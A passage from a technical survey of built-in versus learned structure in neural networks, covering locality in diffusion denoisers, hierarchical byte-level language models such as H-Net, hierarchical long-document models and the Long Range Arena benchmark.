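Artem Lukoianov and colleagues dispute the role of the architecture in a 2025 paper, *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. They start from the best linear denoiser. If the pixels have mean zero and covariance matrix C, it is

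estimate = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹ x

where I is the identity matrix. When the statistics are the same at every position, this multiplies each wave of spatial frequency k by S(k) / (S(k) + σ²), where S(k) is the power spectrum. Photographs have most of their power in coarse patterns, so the denoiser keeps coarse waves and suppresses fine ones that are weaker than the noise. In effect, it averages each pixel with its neighbours. With the spectrum that Ruderman and Bialek measured, doubling σ makes the averaging window about 2.2 times as wide.

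The denoiser in this derivation is local, even though the derivation doesn't involve a convolutional network. Lukoianov and colleagues report that trained networks show similar locality, and that a formula based on the data's correlations matches these networks better than Kamb and Ganguli's formula does.

In both accounts, trained denoisers rely mainly on nearby pixels, but one attributes this to the architecture and the other to the data. The close fit of Kamb and Ganguli's formula doesn't settle the question, because its patch size is adjusted to match the network and would reflect locality from either source. The way the patch size changes with noise favours the data explanation. The architecture is the same at every noise level, so it can't by itself explain why the network uses a wide area at one level and a narrow one at another, whereas the linear formula predicts such a change. But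 a purely linear denoiser doesn't select between training patches, so it can't explain the mosaics.

In this derivation, pairwise correlations are enough for locality, whereas Ingrosso and Goldt's classifier needed edges. The task probably explains the difference, because each of a denoiser's outputs corresponds to a pixel, while a classifier's hidden units have no assigned position.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with image generation also suggest that convolution in the denoiser is unnecessary. They trained diffusion transformers on a compressed 32-by-32 version of ImageNet pictures. Treating each position separately gave slightly better images than grouping positions into 2-by-2 patches. The scores were 2.68 and 2.89 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. However, the compression step had already combined nearby pixels, and the measure does not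 penalise copying, so the result is weak evidence about where novelty comes from.

### A child's and a chick's visual experience

Generic networks might need large image collections only because these are unlike anything a young animal sees and are a poor way to learn. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake tested this by training networks, without labels, on about 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child over two years. Their best networks reached on average about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, and they learned broad categories and roughly where objects were. Results were similar for two other children. Generative models trained on the same video could fill in the outline or colour of a partly hidden object but struggled with finer detail.

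In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood compared ViTs more closely with animals in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* They raised newborn chicks in chambers containing a single object, then built virtual copies of the chambers and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. ViTs trained on those recordings, with only the order of the frames as a teaching signal, learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints, as the chicks had.

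Both studies make it less plausible that useful vision requires convolution. They are weaker evidence that useful vision can be learned from few examples. Two hundred hours is 720,000 seconds, so even one frame per second gives more than half as many images as ImageNet, though many frames are nearly identical. Recognising one object in a bare chamber is also far easier than telling 1,000 classes apart. A ViT still has some built-in structure, because it splits each image into patches and applies the same weights to all of them.

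### The cost in examples

Learning locality, which a convolutional network has before training, can take a very large number of images. In one experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt's network learned it from a fixed training set of 100,000 images per pixel, or 40 million images of 20 by 20 pixels, for a task with two classes. They also found that the higher-order correlations responsible for locality show up clearly only above a certain number of samples.

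A transformer that learns the groups in pretraining can then learn many tasks from fewer examples, but only if those tasks have the same groups. Jelassi and colleagues prove that once their transformer has learned the groups, the number of examples it needs to learn a new feature with the same groups grows only as a power of the logarithm of D, the number of patches. Without knowledge of the groups, any method needs a number of examples that grows as a power of D itself.

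## Hierarchical language models that group bytes into chunks

The designer of a Vision Transformer decides where each patch begins and ends, and the designer of a language model makes a similar choice for text. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. Nearly all language models first convert the bytes into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. This step, called tokenisation, is a one-level hierarchy that people build before training the model.

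The usual method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), builds its list of tokens by counting. It starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and counts again. If "t" and "h" form the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a token, and a later round may join "th" and "e" into "the". The tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3 models has 128,000 tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averages 4.57 bytes per token for English.

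Tokenisation is a hard constraint. The transformer receives one vector for each token, not the letters inside it, and training can't move a badly placed boundary. The boundaries also suit some texts better than others. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) made a token list from English web pages. Its tokens averaged 4.12 bytes on English text but 2.66 on German, so German words broke into many more pieces.

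### Why tokens help

*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) adds the possible advantages of subword tokens, one at a time, to a transformer with 1.7 billion weights that reads plain bytes.

One large benefit came from training on more text. A token model covers more than four times as much text as a byte model in the same number of positions, and so with about the same computation. To imitate this, Gigant and colleagues added together the vectors of each group of four neighbouring bytes during the first 50,000 training steps. After the model went back to single bytes, it quickly overtook an ordinary byte model.

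The token boundaries themselves also helped. Marking the first byte of each token lowered the error, and some of the benefit remained after the researchers removed the marks. Marking the last byte helped more, but only while the marks were present, because they provide information about the next byte. If a token ends after "cat", for example, the next byte is unlikely to be the "s" of "cats". Enlarging the input vocabulary helped only slightly, and predicting whole tokens at once made the model worse.

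So tokenisation both reduces computation and provides a prior about which bytes belong together. A model without a tokeniser has to get these two benefits some other way.

### Fixed lengths, spaces and uncertainty

A hierarchical byte model groups bytes into chunks inside the network. A small encoder reads the bytes, a large main network processes one vector per chunk, and a small decoder turns its outputs into predictions of single bytes. The main network runs on a much shorter sequence, so it can have many more weights for the same computation. These models differ mainly in how they place the chunk boundaries.

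The Hourglass Transformer of 2022 and MegaByte of 2023 used chunks of fixed length. Four-byte chunks happen to split "the cat sat" into words, but they split "a cat sat" into "a ca", "t sa" and "t".

Researchers compare these models in bits per byte, the average number of binary digits that a code based on the model's predictions would need for each byte of text. Lower is better. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained a model with fixed four-byte chunks and a tokenised transformer, each with about 350 million weights, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The chunk model scored 0.963 bits per byte and the tokenised model 0.916. The gap had shrunk from 0.113 after 2 billion bytes to 0.048 at the end. Maliyawala and Lisal ran each model only once and found that a careless evaluation could reverse the result. On computer code the tokenised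 model was ahead, at 0.600 against 0.656, but its score worsened to 0.843 on passages longer than those it had trained on.

SpaceByte, from 2024, starts a new chunk at spaces and similar characters. This suits English but not Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The Byte Latent Transformer, from the same year, uses a separate small model to predict the next byte and starts a new chunk where that prediction is very uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 3 bits when eight next bytes are equally likely and close to zero when one is nearly certain. The next letter is easy to guess after "Shakespe" but much harder to guess after a space. The main network therefore does more computation where the text is harder to predict.

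In all of these designs, a rule or a separate model sets the chunk boundaries. Earlier attempts to learn the boundaries together with the rest of the network had stayed small because training was unstable.

### How H-Net learns its boundaries

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, which learns the chunk boundaries and the language model in a single training run. Its encoder produces a vector for every byte using Mamba-2 layers, which process the sequence in order and compress it into a fixed-size memory.

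Two learned matrices turn each of these vectors into a query qₜ and a key kₜ. The boundary score of byte t compares its query with the key of the byte before:

pₜ = ½ (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A byte starts a new chunk if p is at least 0.5, which happens when the similarity is zero or negative. The first byte always starts a chunk. The table applies the rule to "the cats" with invented similarities.

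| Byte | Similarity to the byte before | Score p | Starts a chunk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | – | 1.00 | Yes |
| h | 0.8 | 0.10 | No |
| e | 0.9 | 0.05 | No |
| space | −0.6 | 0.80 | Yes |
| c | 0.4 | 0.30 | No |
| a | 0.6 | 0.20 | No |
| t | 0.8 | 0.10 | No |
| s | −0.1 | 0.55 | Yes |

The chunks are "the", " cat" and "s". H-Net keeps the encoder's vectors for the three bytes that start a chunk and drops the other five. Because the encoder has already read the earlier bytes, the kept vectors can still carry information about them. The main network, usually a transformer, then processes three vectors instead of eight.

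The threshold creates a problem for training. Raising the score of "s" from 0.55 to 0.56 changes no boundary, so backpropagation can't tell whether a higher score would be better. H-Net solves this by blending each chunk with the ones before it. If ẑ is the main network's output for a chunk and P is the score of the chunk's first byte, the smoothed output is

z̄ₜ = Pₜ ẑₜ + (1 − Pₜ) z̄ₜ₋₁

where t now counts chunks. In the example, the third chunk becomes 55% its own output, 36% that of " cat" and 9% that of "the". A small change in a score now changes the output slightly, which gives training a direction to follow. Smoothing also limits the damage from a doubtful boundary, since a chunk with a low score mostly continues the previous one. When Hwang and colleagues removed the smoothing, the number of chunks fluctuated severely during training and the predictions got much worse.

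H-Net then gives every byte the smoothed vector of the latest chunk and adds a transformed copy of the byte's own encoder vector to restore the details lost in chunking. The decoder, made of more Mamba-2 layers, uses the result to predict the next byte.

Left alone, the network might make every byte a chunk or make hardly any chunks. An extra term in the training loss therefore sets a target of one boundary for every N bytes:

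N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

F is the fraction of bytes that start a chunk, and G is the average score. With N = 6, the loss term is 1 when F and G are both 1/6, and 6 when every byte starts a chunk. Training can adjust G but can't adjust F directly, because F comes from counting boundaries. The slope of the loss term with respect to G is N(NF − 1)/(N − 1). This is positive when there are too many boundaries (F above 1/N), so training lowers the scores. In "the cats", F is 3/8 and G is 0.39, which gives a loss of 1.33 and pushes the scores down.

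Hwang and colleagues give this term a weight of only 0.03, which makes the target a soft preference. With a target of six bytes per chunk, one-stage H-Nets settled at about 4.8, close to the 4.6 bytes per token of the GPT-2 tokeniser used for comparison. The main network can also be another H-Net, which groups chunks into larger chunks. The two-stage version had targets of three bytes per chunk and three chunks per larger chunk, and its larger chunks ended up with about seven bytes each.

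### Results on English

Hwang and colleagues trained every model on the same English web text, equivalent to 100 billion tokens. The models in the table used nearly the same computation per byte as a tokenised transformer with 760 million weights. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests of language and common sense.

| Model | Boundaries | Bits per byte | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenised transformer | BPE | 0.756 | 53.3% |
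| Byte transformer | None | 0.859 | 44.1% |
| MambaByte | None | 0.845 | 44.3% |
| H-Net variant | Every six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6% |
| H-Net variant | Spaces | 0.755 | 53.4% |
| H-Net | Learned, one stage | 0.755 | 53.6% |
| H-Net | Learned, two stages | 0.743 | 55.5% |

Byte models without hierarchy did much worse. Even grouping bytes into chunks of six, regardless of content, closed about three quarters of the gap between MambaByte and the tokenised transformer.

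The flat byte transformer had only 210 million weights, because running every layer on every byte limits how large a model can be within a fixed computation budget. Size alone doesn't explain why it did worse, though. Hwang and colleagues also built a flat byte transformer with about as many weights as the two-stage H-Net, but used only some of them for each byte to keep the computation equal. This model did better than the smaller one but stayed far behind both H-Nets.

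*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that flat byte models were better than token models at equal numbers of weights but worse at equal computation. The byte models had some help with local structure, including extra vectors for short runs of bytes and convolutions 16 positions wide instead of four. The researchers also fed them averages of four neighbouring bytes early in training, much as Gigant and colleagues did.

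In a larger set of experiments, where the tokenised transformer had 1.3 billion weights, the H-Nets started behind it and then overtook it. The H-Net with boundaries at spaces overtook it after about 200 billion bytes of training, the one with a single learned stage after about 100 billion, and the one with two learned stages after about 30 billion. At the end of training, the two-stage H-Net reached 0.715 bits per byte and the transformer 0.730. The smaller two-stage H-Net, with 870 million weights, matched the average accuracy of the 1.3-billion-weight transformer.

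Learned boundaries made less difference on English than these crossing points suggest. In the larger experiments, the version that split at spaces finished slightly ahead of the one-stage H-Net, at 0.726 against 0.728, though it had more weights. The one-stage H-Net had itself mostly learned to split at spaces. Adding a second stage did bring a clear gain. Its larger chunks included whole words and phrases like "the backbone" and "such as".

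Better network design also contributed. All three versions compared here placed boundaries at spaces. The smaller SpaceByte model scored 0.791. Replacing its transformer encoder and decoder with Mamba-2 and adjusting the layers brought the score to 0.760, and changes to training then brought it to 0.755. The 0.791 score may be slightly unfair to SpaceByte, because the copy left out a learning-rate adjustment that the original used.

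### Chinese, code and DNA

Learned boundaries should help most where spaces are a poor guide. On Chinese text, Hwang and colleagues compared the larger two-stage H-Net with a transformer that used Llama 3's multilingual tokeniser. The H-Net moved ahead after about 25 billion bytes and finished at 0.703 bits per byte, against 0.740 for the transformer and 0.748 for the version that split at spaces. On a Chinese test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the H-Net scored 66.3% and the transformer 59.9%. Llama 3's tokens averaged only 3.6 bytes on this text, little more than one Chinese character, so a tokeniser designed for Chinese might have made the transformer more competitive.

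On computer code, both H-Nets easily beat the tokenised transformer, scoring 0.3161 and 0.3163 against its 0.3376 (lower is better). Learning the chunk boundaries brought no real advantage over placing them at spaces. Programmers already use spaces and line breaks to mark the structure of code.

DNA has no such marks. On the human genome, H-Nets needed about 3.6 times less data than flat networks to reach the same accuracy. The flat networks, one a transformer and the other built from Mamba-2 layers, read single DNA letters, so this figure isn't a comparison with a tokeniser. They were also smaller, with about 30 million weights against roughly 65 million for the H-Nets. The difference in final performance was modest. With a transformer as the main network, the H-Net lowered perplexity (the number of equally likely letters that would be as hard to predict) from 2.77 to 2.71.

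### Built-in levels and learned boundaries

H-Net's designers choose the number of levels and the approximate chunk size, and they build in the assumption that boundaries belong where neighbouring vectors differ. The network learns the rest from data. The results support building in a hierarchy, because a network with one beat a flat byte network by a wide margin at equal computation. They also support learning the boundaries. Tokenisation, which fixes both the boundaries and the level, performed better at first but lost that advantage as data grew, which is the pattern Sutton describes.

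Learning the boundaries can't explain the whole delay, because the version that split at spaces had none to learn and still needed the most data to overtake the transformer. A more likely cause is that every byte model has to learn to turn spellings into useful vectors, whereas a tokeniser gives each common word its own vector from the start. The tokeniser thus reduces the number of examples needed, as supporters of built-in structure would expect, but this advantage faded with more data and the learning curves crossed.

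It is uncertain how far the crossing generalises. Hwang and colleagues tested two model sizes and did not fit scaling laws, so they haven't shown that H-Net has a better scaling exponent. The usual calculation of bits per byte also slightly overstates the error of tokenised models, because it counts only one way of dividing a text into tokens and ignores the probability the model gives to others. H-Net's higher accuracy on the language tests doesn't depend on that calculation.

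A flat network, without built-in levels, can also learn chunks. Wang and colleagues had their billion-weight byte model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and several successive letters of the copy drew on the same position. The researchers then averaged the vectors in each chunk of about four bytes and, without retraining the model, ran 7 of its 28 layers on these averages alone. Performance on several tasks stayed close to normal, but the same change badly damaged a token model. So transformers can learn to group bytes, much as some learn locality in images, and the main benefit of building the levels in may be that it saves computation.

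The best chunk size also gets somewhat smaller as more computation becomes available. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 versions of the Byte Latent Transformer, with 50 million to 7 billion weights and an average chunk of between 1 and 12 bytes. For English, the best average was 3.7 bytes at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 3.3 bytes at 2 × 10²¹. Tokenised models showed the same downward trend, but the two fitted formulas give different rates of decline. If they held far beyond the data, single bytes would become the best choice at about 10²⁵ operations under one formula and about 10³⁶ under the other.

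The best size also varies with language. At 10²⁰ operations, it was 5.7 bytes for Russian and 8.1 for Hindi, whose scripts use more bytes per letter than the Latin alphabet. Popular multilingual tokenisers use tokens that are too long for English and much too short for Hindi. A hand-made prior can cause this kind of mismatch, and a learned one might correct it. However, H-Net learns only where the boundaries go, and its designer must still set a target size.

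### Larger models and successors

Hierarchical byte models with simpler rules for placing boundaries have worked at larger sizes. Neitemeier and colleagues built models with up to 7 billion weights that split text at spaces, and trained them on about 1.2 trillion bytes. With equal computation and data, they matched tokenised transformers on standard tests. When the researchers continued training English models on German, the hierarchical model trained almost twice as fast as the tokenised one, did better on German and kept more of what it had learned before. German words averaged 7.25 bytes in this data and the transformer's tokens 2.66 bytes, so the hierarchical model's main network had far fewer positions to process. "Byte Latent Transformer" reports that models scaled to 8 billion weights and 4 trillion bytes of training data also matched tokenised models.

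The largest successors have partly returned to the tokeniser. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted Olmo 3, a tokenised model with 7 billion weights, into a hierarchical byte model, and trained its boundary predictor to copy the original tokeniser instead of learning boundaries freely. The resulting model came close to Olmo 3 on most kinds of test. It scored 40.7% on code, against 39.5% for Olmo 3, but 48.9% on mathematics, against 55.3%. It did far better on spelling tasks, for which it had extra training data.

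Bolmo copies the tokeniser's boundaries partly because tokenisers look ahead. A tokeniser might put a boundary after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". H-Net's score uses only the bytes up to the current one, so it has to treat "Wor" the same way in both. Bolmo's boundary predictor also uses the next byte when it reads a prompt, and it agreed with the tokeniser more than 99% of the time. Look-ahead is hard to combine with H-Net's way of learning, because if the score could depend on the next byte and take any value between 0 and 1, the network could use the exact value to pass the decoder the byte it is meant to predict.

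Minixhofer and colleagues also tested the published two-stage H-Net, which averaged 53.2% on their tests, against 58.3% for a tokenised Olmo model of similar size. The models had different training data, so the gap isn't a failure to replicate the original H-Net results. But it illustrates their explanation of why all the leading language models still used tokens at the end of 2025: developers keep improving the data and training methods of tokenised models, and a byte model trained from scratch has to catch up. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) takes a similar shortcut by transferring an existing model's abilities to an H-Net.

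Tests of freely learned boundaries have remained smaller. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, trained one-stage H-Nets with up to 1.3 billion weights. They consider a fixed target chunk size a weakness because it needs manual tuning, so they raised the target from 5 to 6.5 bytes during training. They report steadier training and better final results than with a fixed target, and bits per byte competitive with a tokenised Llama model. The schedule still needs tuning because it has its own settings, including a loss threshold chosen from an earlier training run.

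Speed is another obstacle. Hwang and colleagues estimate that H-Net may take up to twice as long to train as a flat model, because current software handles chunks of varying length poorly. A byte model also has to generate several bytes for every token that a token-based model would generate. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) uses learned chunks to speed up generation. Its model, with 373 million weights, predicts several bytes of a chunk at once and keeps them until its confidence in one falls below 90%. It gave one of the best available combinations of speed and quality on three of four tasks. On the fourth, translation from Spanish, it was faster than comparable hierarchical models but slightly less accurate.

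## Paragraphs, chapters and books: structure in long-document models

H-Net learns chunks about as long as a word or a short phrase. Writers divide their texts into much larger units, such as paragraphs and chapters, and a model that uses these units can avoid comparing every word of a book with every other word.

### The cost of reading a book

A book of 130,000 tokens, about 325 pages, might have 20 chapters of 50 paragraphs, with 130 tokens in each paragraph. Full attention computes 130,000² = 1.69 × 10¹⁰ scores per head in each layer. Comparing only tokens within a paragraph, paragraphs within a chapter and chapters within the book takes about 1.7 × 10⁷ scores, roughly a thousand times fewer. Nearly all of these come from the token comparisons, which take 1,000 × 130² = 16,900,000 scores, while the paragraph and chapter comparisons add only 50,400.

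The drawback is that distant words connect only through summaries. Suppose page 3 mentions an unlocked door that matters on page 300. The summary of chapter 1 condenses 6,500 tokens. If that summary or the summary of the door's paragraph omits the door, the model can't recover it at page 300. A model that reads in order also has to form these summaries before it reaches the page that shows which details matter.

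### Coarser views of distant text

*Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues, 2020) tested three designs that process text at several scales. A model might keep single tokens at the finest scale and average blocks of 4 and 16 tokens at the coarser ones. A passage of 512 tokens then becomes 32 vectors at the coarsest scale, where attention needs 1,024 scores instead of 262,144. The "top-down" design processes the coarse version first and adds detail in later layers. The "bottom-up" design builds coarse vectors from fine ones, then lets each token draw on all of them. The "retina" design keeps recent tokens separate and averages distant ones, as the eye sees fine detail only at the centre of its view.

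On a large collection of books, a 30-layer multi-scale model predicted text better than a plain transformer with fewer than half as many layers, and used 23% less memory. A 26-layer top-down model generated text about 30% faster than a plain 14-layer one. The hierarchy saved memory and time, which let the designers add layers, but these results don't show that a hierarchical model learns more from the same examples.

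Coarse views lose little partly because most words depend on their neighbours. When Subramanian and colleagues gave a transformer only the last 8 or 16 tokens instead of 512, its predictions became slightly worse. Full detail for the last 8 tokens plus a coarse view of the rest worked about as well as full detail throughout. But an average over all words can hide failures on the few that depend on something far away, such as the unlocked door.

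*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) found that a similar coarse level helped more as training sequences grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens. This trend is expected, although 2,048 tokens is only about five pages of the book.

### Attention along sentences and sections

Fixed-length blocks don't line up with sentence boundaries. The Hierarchical Document Transformer (*HDT*; He, Flicke and colleagues, 2024) instead follows the document's own divisions. It adds an extra token, called an anchor, at the start of the document and of each section and sentence. Words attend to the other words in their sentence and to its anchor. Sentence anchors attend to each other within a section and to the section's anchor, and section anchors attend to each other and to the document's anchor.

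Information from a word in one section reaches a word in another in five steps: up to the sentence anchor, up to the section anchor, across to the other section's anchor, down to a sentence anchor, and down to the word. Each layer allows one step, so a round trip between page 300 and page 3 takes ten layers, and the 12-layer version has room for one. Unlike a strict pyramid of summaries, this design keeps all the words and updates every level in every layer, so later text can influence which details the anchors carry.

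The hierarchy clearly helped on ListOps, where the structure is exact. Each input is a nested calculation such as MAX(2, MIN(5, 9)), and the network must give the result. BERT, a standard transformer, scored 75.9%, while a network whose attention followed the brackets scored 79.7%. Restricting attention further, so that numbers did not attend to their operators or to each other, raised accuracy to 86.2%.

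He and colleagues report that on real documents their models matched or beat earlier models with 5 to 20 times fewer pretraining steps. In one test, models ranked scientific papers by how closely they related to a given paper. The hierarchical model scored 66.3 after about 10,000 steps. Longformer, which uses a sliding window, scored 61.5 after 64,000 steps, and HAT, which divides text into segments of fixed length, scored 64.6 after 50,000. Both older models also started from pretrained weights.

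Part of this lead comes from the training data. When He and colleagues left scientific papers out of pretraining, their model scored 64.8, about level with HAT. Training steps are also an imperfect measure of data, because one step can cover more text in one model than in another. In a cleaner test, He and colleagues trained Longformer from scratch in the same setting, and the hierarchical model's error still fell faster than Longformer's.

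After fine-tuning on 19,000 examples, the hierarchical model scored 70.6, slightly above the 70.2 that SciNCL, an earlier system, reached with 684,000. SciNCL still scored 68.7 with only 19,000 examples, so the 36-fold difference in training data overstates the hierarchical model's advantage. The inputs also differed, as SciNCL used only titles and abstracts while the hierarchical model used whole papers.

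Another experiment measured how much information the anchors lose. A second network summarized four aspects of each article from the section anchors alone, from the section and sentence anchors, or from the anchors and all the words. The scores measure overlap with human summaries.

| What the summariser could read | Purpose | Method | Findings | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section anchors | 30.70 | 17.65 | 17.15 | 18.90 |
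| Section and sentence anchors | 34.29 | 19.72 | 18.38 | 20.53 |
| Anchors and all words | 40.60 | 22.21 | 22.11 | 22.11 |

Section anchors alone therefore kept much of the information needed for a summary, but access to the words helped in every case. That access should matter even more for looking up a single fact.

For texts without marked sections, He and colleagues treated every 32 sentences as a section. Their model still averaged 31.4 over seven tasks, against 29.2 for a version of Longformer, so grouping sentences can help even when the groups don't match the author's own. But on questions about whole books and film scripts, the hierarchical model scored 14.2, below Longformer's 18.5. These models had fewer than 200 million weights, and He and colleagues leave open whether hierarchical language models improve with scale as ordinary ones do.

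### Predicting whole sentences

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) applied a hierarchy at a much larger scale. A fixed encoder turns each sentence into one vector, a transformer predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a fixed decoder turns that vector back into words. Many different sentences could come next, and a network that minimises squared error learns to predict their average, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. The larger model therefore uses diffusion, which generates one possible continuation.

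This model had 7 billion weights and trained on 142 billion sentences, which averaged 19 tokens. At that length, the 130,000-token book becomes about 6,800 vectors, and attention over them needs 1/361 as many scores as attention over the tokens. The model's window held 2,048 sentences, or about 30% of the book.

On short news articles, the sentence model's summaries overlapped more with human ones than did those of Llama 3.1, a token model with 8 billion weights. The sentence model scored 36.5 and Llama 35.0 on one collection, and 23.7 and 20.4 on another. On documents of about 5,000 words, where a hierarchy should help more, the sentence model scored 29.4 and Llama 42.9 when the task was to shorten them to a tenth of their length. Barrault and colleagues note that their model was trained on few long documents and that Llama's training data might have included the test documents. The result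 still doesn't support the idea that working in sentences improves long-range understanding.

The sentence vectors are a weak point. When Barrault and colleagues added small amounts of noise to them, some decoded into text with a very different meaning. The most fragile 5% typically came from sentences with links, references, identification codes or numbers. A summary of page 3 is therefore most likely to garble details that readers can't recover from the rest of the text.

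They also added a level above the sentence. At each paragraph break, a smaller version of the model predicted a vector that described the next paragraph, then wrote the paragraph. A language model rated the resulting texts for coherence on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rose from 2.74 to 2.82, a statistically significant but small difference.

### Hierarchy in the procedure

A designer can also leave the network unchanged and build the hierarchy into the procedure for using it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) did this with GPT-3, an ordinary transformer that could read only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut a book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries, and the model summarised those, until one summary covered the whole book. Each round shortened the text by a factor of 5 to 10.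 At a factor of 10, a 130,000-token book would shrink to 13,000 tokens, then 1,300, then 130.

The same network did every round of summarising, so what it learned from summarising passages also helped it summarise summaries. Training on only the first part of each book's tree worked about as well as training on the whole tree. Because the intermediate summaries were ordinary text, people could judge each step without reading the book and trace a statement back to its passage.

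Wu and colleagues tested the method on 40 popular books published in 2020. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7 from people who had read the book, but the model's summaries were much worse on average than human ones. They often read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that she was being asked to dance. Mistakes like this carried over into higher-level summaries and accumulated, so summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries produced at any single step.

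Some themes never reached the final summary. Small hints of resentment throughout a novel, for example, may each be too minor for their chapter's summary, even though together they are central to the story. A test with questions about books and film scripts measured the loss of detail. A question-answering model scored 18.5 when it read only the final summary and 21.0 when it read the summaries one level below. A system that searched the original text for relevant passages scored 32.0. The question-answering model had not been trained on these questions, which probably explains part of the gap between 21.0 and 32.0.

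Putting structure in the procedure lets people drop it later without redesigning the network. Models with windows longer than 130,000 tokens can read the whole book at once, but they don't necessarily use what they read. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) tested nine language models and found that they had become better at locating a fact anywhere in the text, but that their results still depended on how far apart the facts were when several were relevant.

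### The Long Range Arena

The best-known dispute about built-in structure for long sequences concerns a benchmark called the Long Range Arena, which Yi Tay and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has six tasks:

- ListOps, with inputs of up to 2,000 tokens
- judging whether a film review is positive, from its individual bytes
- deciding whether one paper cites another, also from bytes
- classifying CIFAR-10 images, given as a row of 1,024 grey pixels
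- Pathfinder, which asks whether a dashed line connects two dots in a picture of 1,024 pixels
- Path-X, the same task with 16,384 pixels.

Transformers did badly. They averaged 53.7%, and on Path-X they did no better than guessing. In 2022, a state space model called S4 averaged 86.1%. State space models read a sequence in order and update a memory vector x with each input u:

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ

yₜ = Cxₜ

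Here A, B and C are learned matrices, and y is the output. Substituting the first equation into itself gives

yₜ = Σₖ CAᵏB uₜ₋ₖ

which is a convolution whose kernel, CAᵏB, can be as long as the input. It shares weights across positions. It also has a soft preference for locality, because the powers of A shrink with distance in a stable model. If A is the single number 0.99, an input 100 steps back has 37% of the weight of the current one, and an input 1,000 steps back has 0.004%. S4 starts training with kernels that fade slowly.

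Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, showed that transformers can learn such a prior from the benchmark's own data. Earlier results had suggested that transformers couldn't handle long sequences without one built in. Before training a network on the labels, Amos and colleagues trained it to predict missing or upcoming parts of the same training inputs, using no extra examples. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks.

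| Network | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on the task's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.7% | 81.8% |
| Larger transformer with relative positions | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

S4 led the original transformer by 32 points when trained from scratch, but with pretraining it led the larger transformer by less than one point. This is strong evidence that pretraining can supply a prior that the architecture lacks. Amos and colleagues also found that pretraining still helped when both approaches used the same total computation, so the extra training time did not explain the gain.

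Even without pretraining, the larger transformer closed nearly two thirds of the original gap. One of its changes was a rotary position encoding, a kind of relative encoding. Amos and colleagues also kept some built-in structure for the longest inputs by splitting attention into blocks of 4,096 positions, with each block attending only to itself and its neighbours.

The prior has to suit the data. A small language model pretrained on a large collection of text averaged 68.0%, compared with 62.8% for the same network without pretraining. Pretraining on the tasks' own inputs did far better, though the language model also had to switch from word pieces to single characters and pixels.

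When pretrained, S4 learned different kernels for different tasks. On film reviews, the kernels became more local than the ones S4 usually starts with. On Path-X, they had peaks every 128 positions, which is the width of the picture, so the network had learned which pixels lay directly above and below each other. Pretraining also helped S4 much more when examples were scarce, with gains of up to 30%, so even a network with a well-chosen prior can benefit from learning a more specific one.

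Pretraining raised S4's accuracy from 67.8% to 87.1% on a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, while full attention required too much computation to run. At that length, the built-in structure was necessary to reduce computation, whatever its effect on learning.

### Short-range answers to long-range tasks

Good scores on the Long Range Arena are often weak evidence that a model uses distant connections. In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks with short kernels on five of the tasks. With a kernel of 5 and four layers, each unit depends on at most 17 bytes, or about three words, before the network combines all positions for its answer. This network scored 89.0% on film reviews and 90.3% on citations, compared with 90.4% and 91.3% for MEGA, then the best model on the benchmark.

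Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that most of the performance comes from short-range patterns. This is convincing for text but less so for Pathfinder, where guessing gives 50%. Kernels of up to 31 scored at most about 52%, and a kernel of 61 reached 72.3%, compared with MEGA's 96.0%. On ListOps, no short kernel scored above 52.9%, while MEGA scored 63.1%.

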